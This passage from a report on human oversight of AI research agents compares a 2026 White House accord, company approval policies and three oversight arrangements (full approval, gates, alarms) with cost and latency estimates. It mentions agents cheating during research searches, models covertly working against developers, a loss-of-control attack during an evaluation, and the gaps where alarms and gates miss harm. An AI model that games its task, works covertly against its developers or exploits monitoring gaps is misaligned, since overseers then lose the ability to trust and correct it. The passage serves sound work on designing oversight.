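The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) is voluntary, and its four layers of oversight create no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single method of testing. The accord does not require a person to approve a particular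 run or release, though the committee gives the board a clearer duty to act on what it learns. The companies also accept that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

| Rule | Human approval | Documentation and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | Risk report every three to six months; outside review in some cases |
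| Google DeepMind's framework | Governance function, for release and high-risk internal use | Safety case at the critical levels |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Company leadership, before deploying a High-level model | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Several senior managers, each with a veto (being introduced) | Safety documentation before a run continues |
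| California and EU duties | No official approval | Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports |
| White House accord | None for a particular run or release | Internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight |

OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. These evaluators can reveal a problem, but OpenAI still decides whether to act on it.

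Courts can hold a company accountable even if no rule required it to seek approval. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it would be little use after a catastrophe that left no working courts.

### Three ways to arrange oversight

A laboratory could have people approve every step of the research, approve it only at set points, or step in only when an alarm goes off. As a rough guide to the costs, one search from the ten-failures study produced about 150 methods in 48 hours, and the agents' model fees came to about $960.

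The table assumes that a person paid $150 an hour needs half an hour to check a method, or eight hours to examine the winning one thoroughly. It also assumes that 2.4% of the methods involve cheating, and that the alarm catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Apart from the fees, the pay and the rate of confirmed cheating, these figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Human time | Cost of that time | What it tends to miss |
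|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every method | 75 hours | $11,250 | Faults that tired reviewers overlook, and problems visible only across many methods |
| Approval of the winner | 8 hours | $1,200 | Harm done during the search |
| Intervention on alarm | About 5 hours | About $770 | Anything that does not trigger the alarm |

Approving every method would cost almost 12 times as much as running the agents. One reviewer would need nearly two working weeks to check two days of research, unless the laboratory slowed the agents down. The reviewer would also be looking for rare faults in a long series of mostly sound methods, and people did badly at this in the experiments. A reviewer who checks each step separately could also miss a false assumption that many steps share.

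Approval at set points, or *gates*, lets people spend their time on the decisions that matter most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it advances to the next stage. But agents can do harm between gates. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a review before release would have come too late. Evidence can also accumulate so quickly that reviewers see only a summary, which an agent may have written. And a team that has spent months and a lot of money reaching a gate will be under pressure to let the model through.

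Having people intervene when an alarm is raised takes the least human time, and it can work while the agents are running. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the concern is a likely serious violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can halt the research models' output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop.

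Most of the delay therefore comes before the order. An agent issuing one command every ten seconds could issue 360 in that hour, more than the 264 in a typical HackBench record of a whole research task. For irreversible actions, an automatic pause is safer than waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's September guidelines include such a pause for high-priority alerts that nobody acknowledges in time.

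The larger problem with alarms is that they miss honest mistakes. A monitor for misconduct would not flag an agent that sincerely draws the wrong conclusion from a weak experiment. People can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of the work that raised no alarm. If 2% of that work contained a serious fault, a sample of 150 items would include at least one faulty item about 95% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the fault, and they would learn that a problem exists without finding every case.

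The arrangements suit different decisions, so a laboratory would do better to combine them. Irreversible actions, such as giving an agent access to an outside network, should be rare enough for a person to approve or reject each one. Gates suit decisions to begin a large training run, release a model, or use it to automate research. Alarms and random samples can cover the thousands of ordinary experiments in between.

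The form of human oversight also affects who can fairly be held responsible for a failure. If people approve every step, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, even when the workload made careful review impossible. If an executive signs off only at set checkpoints, that executive is responsible, provided they could understand the evidence and refuse. If people step in only when a monitor raises an alarm, responsibility lies mainly with whoever decided what the monitor should look for, how many people would be on call and whether those people could stop a run without asking permission.
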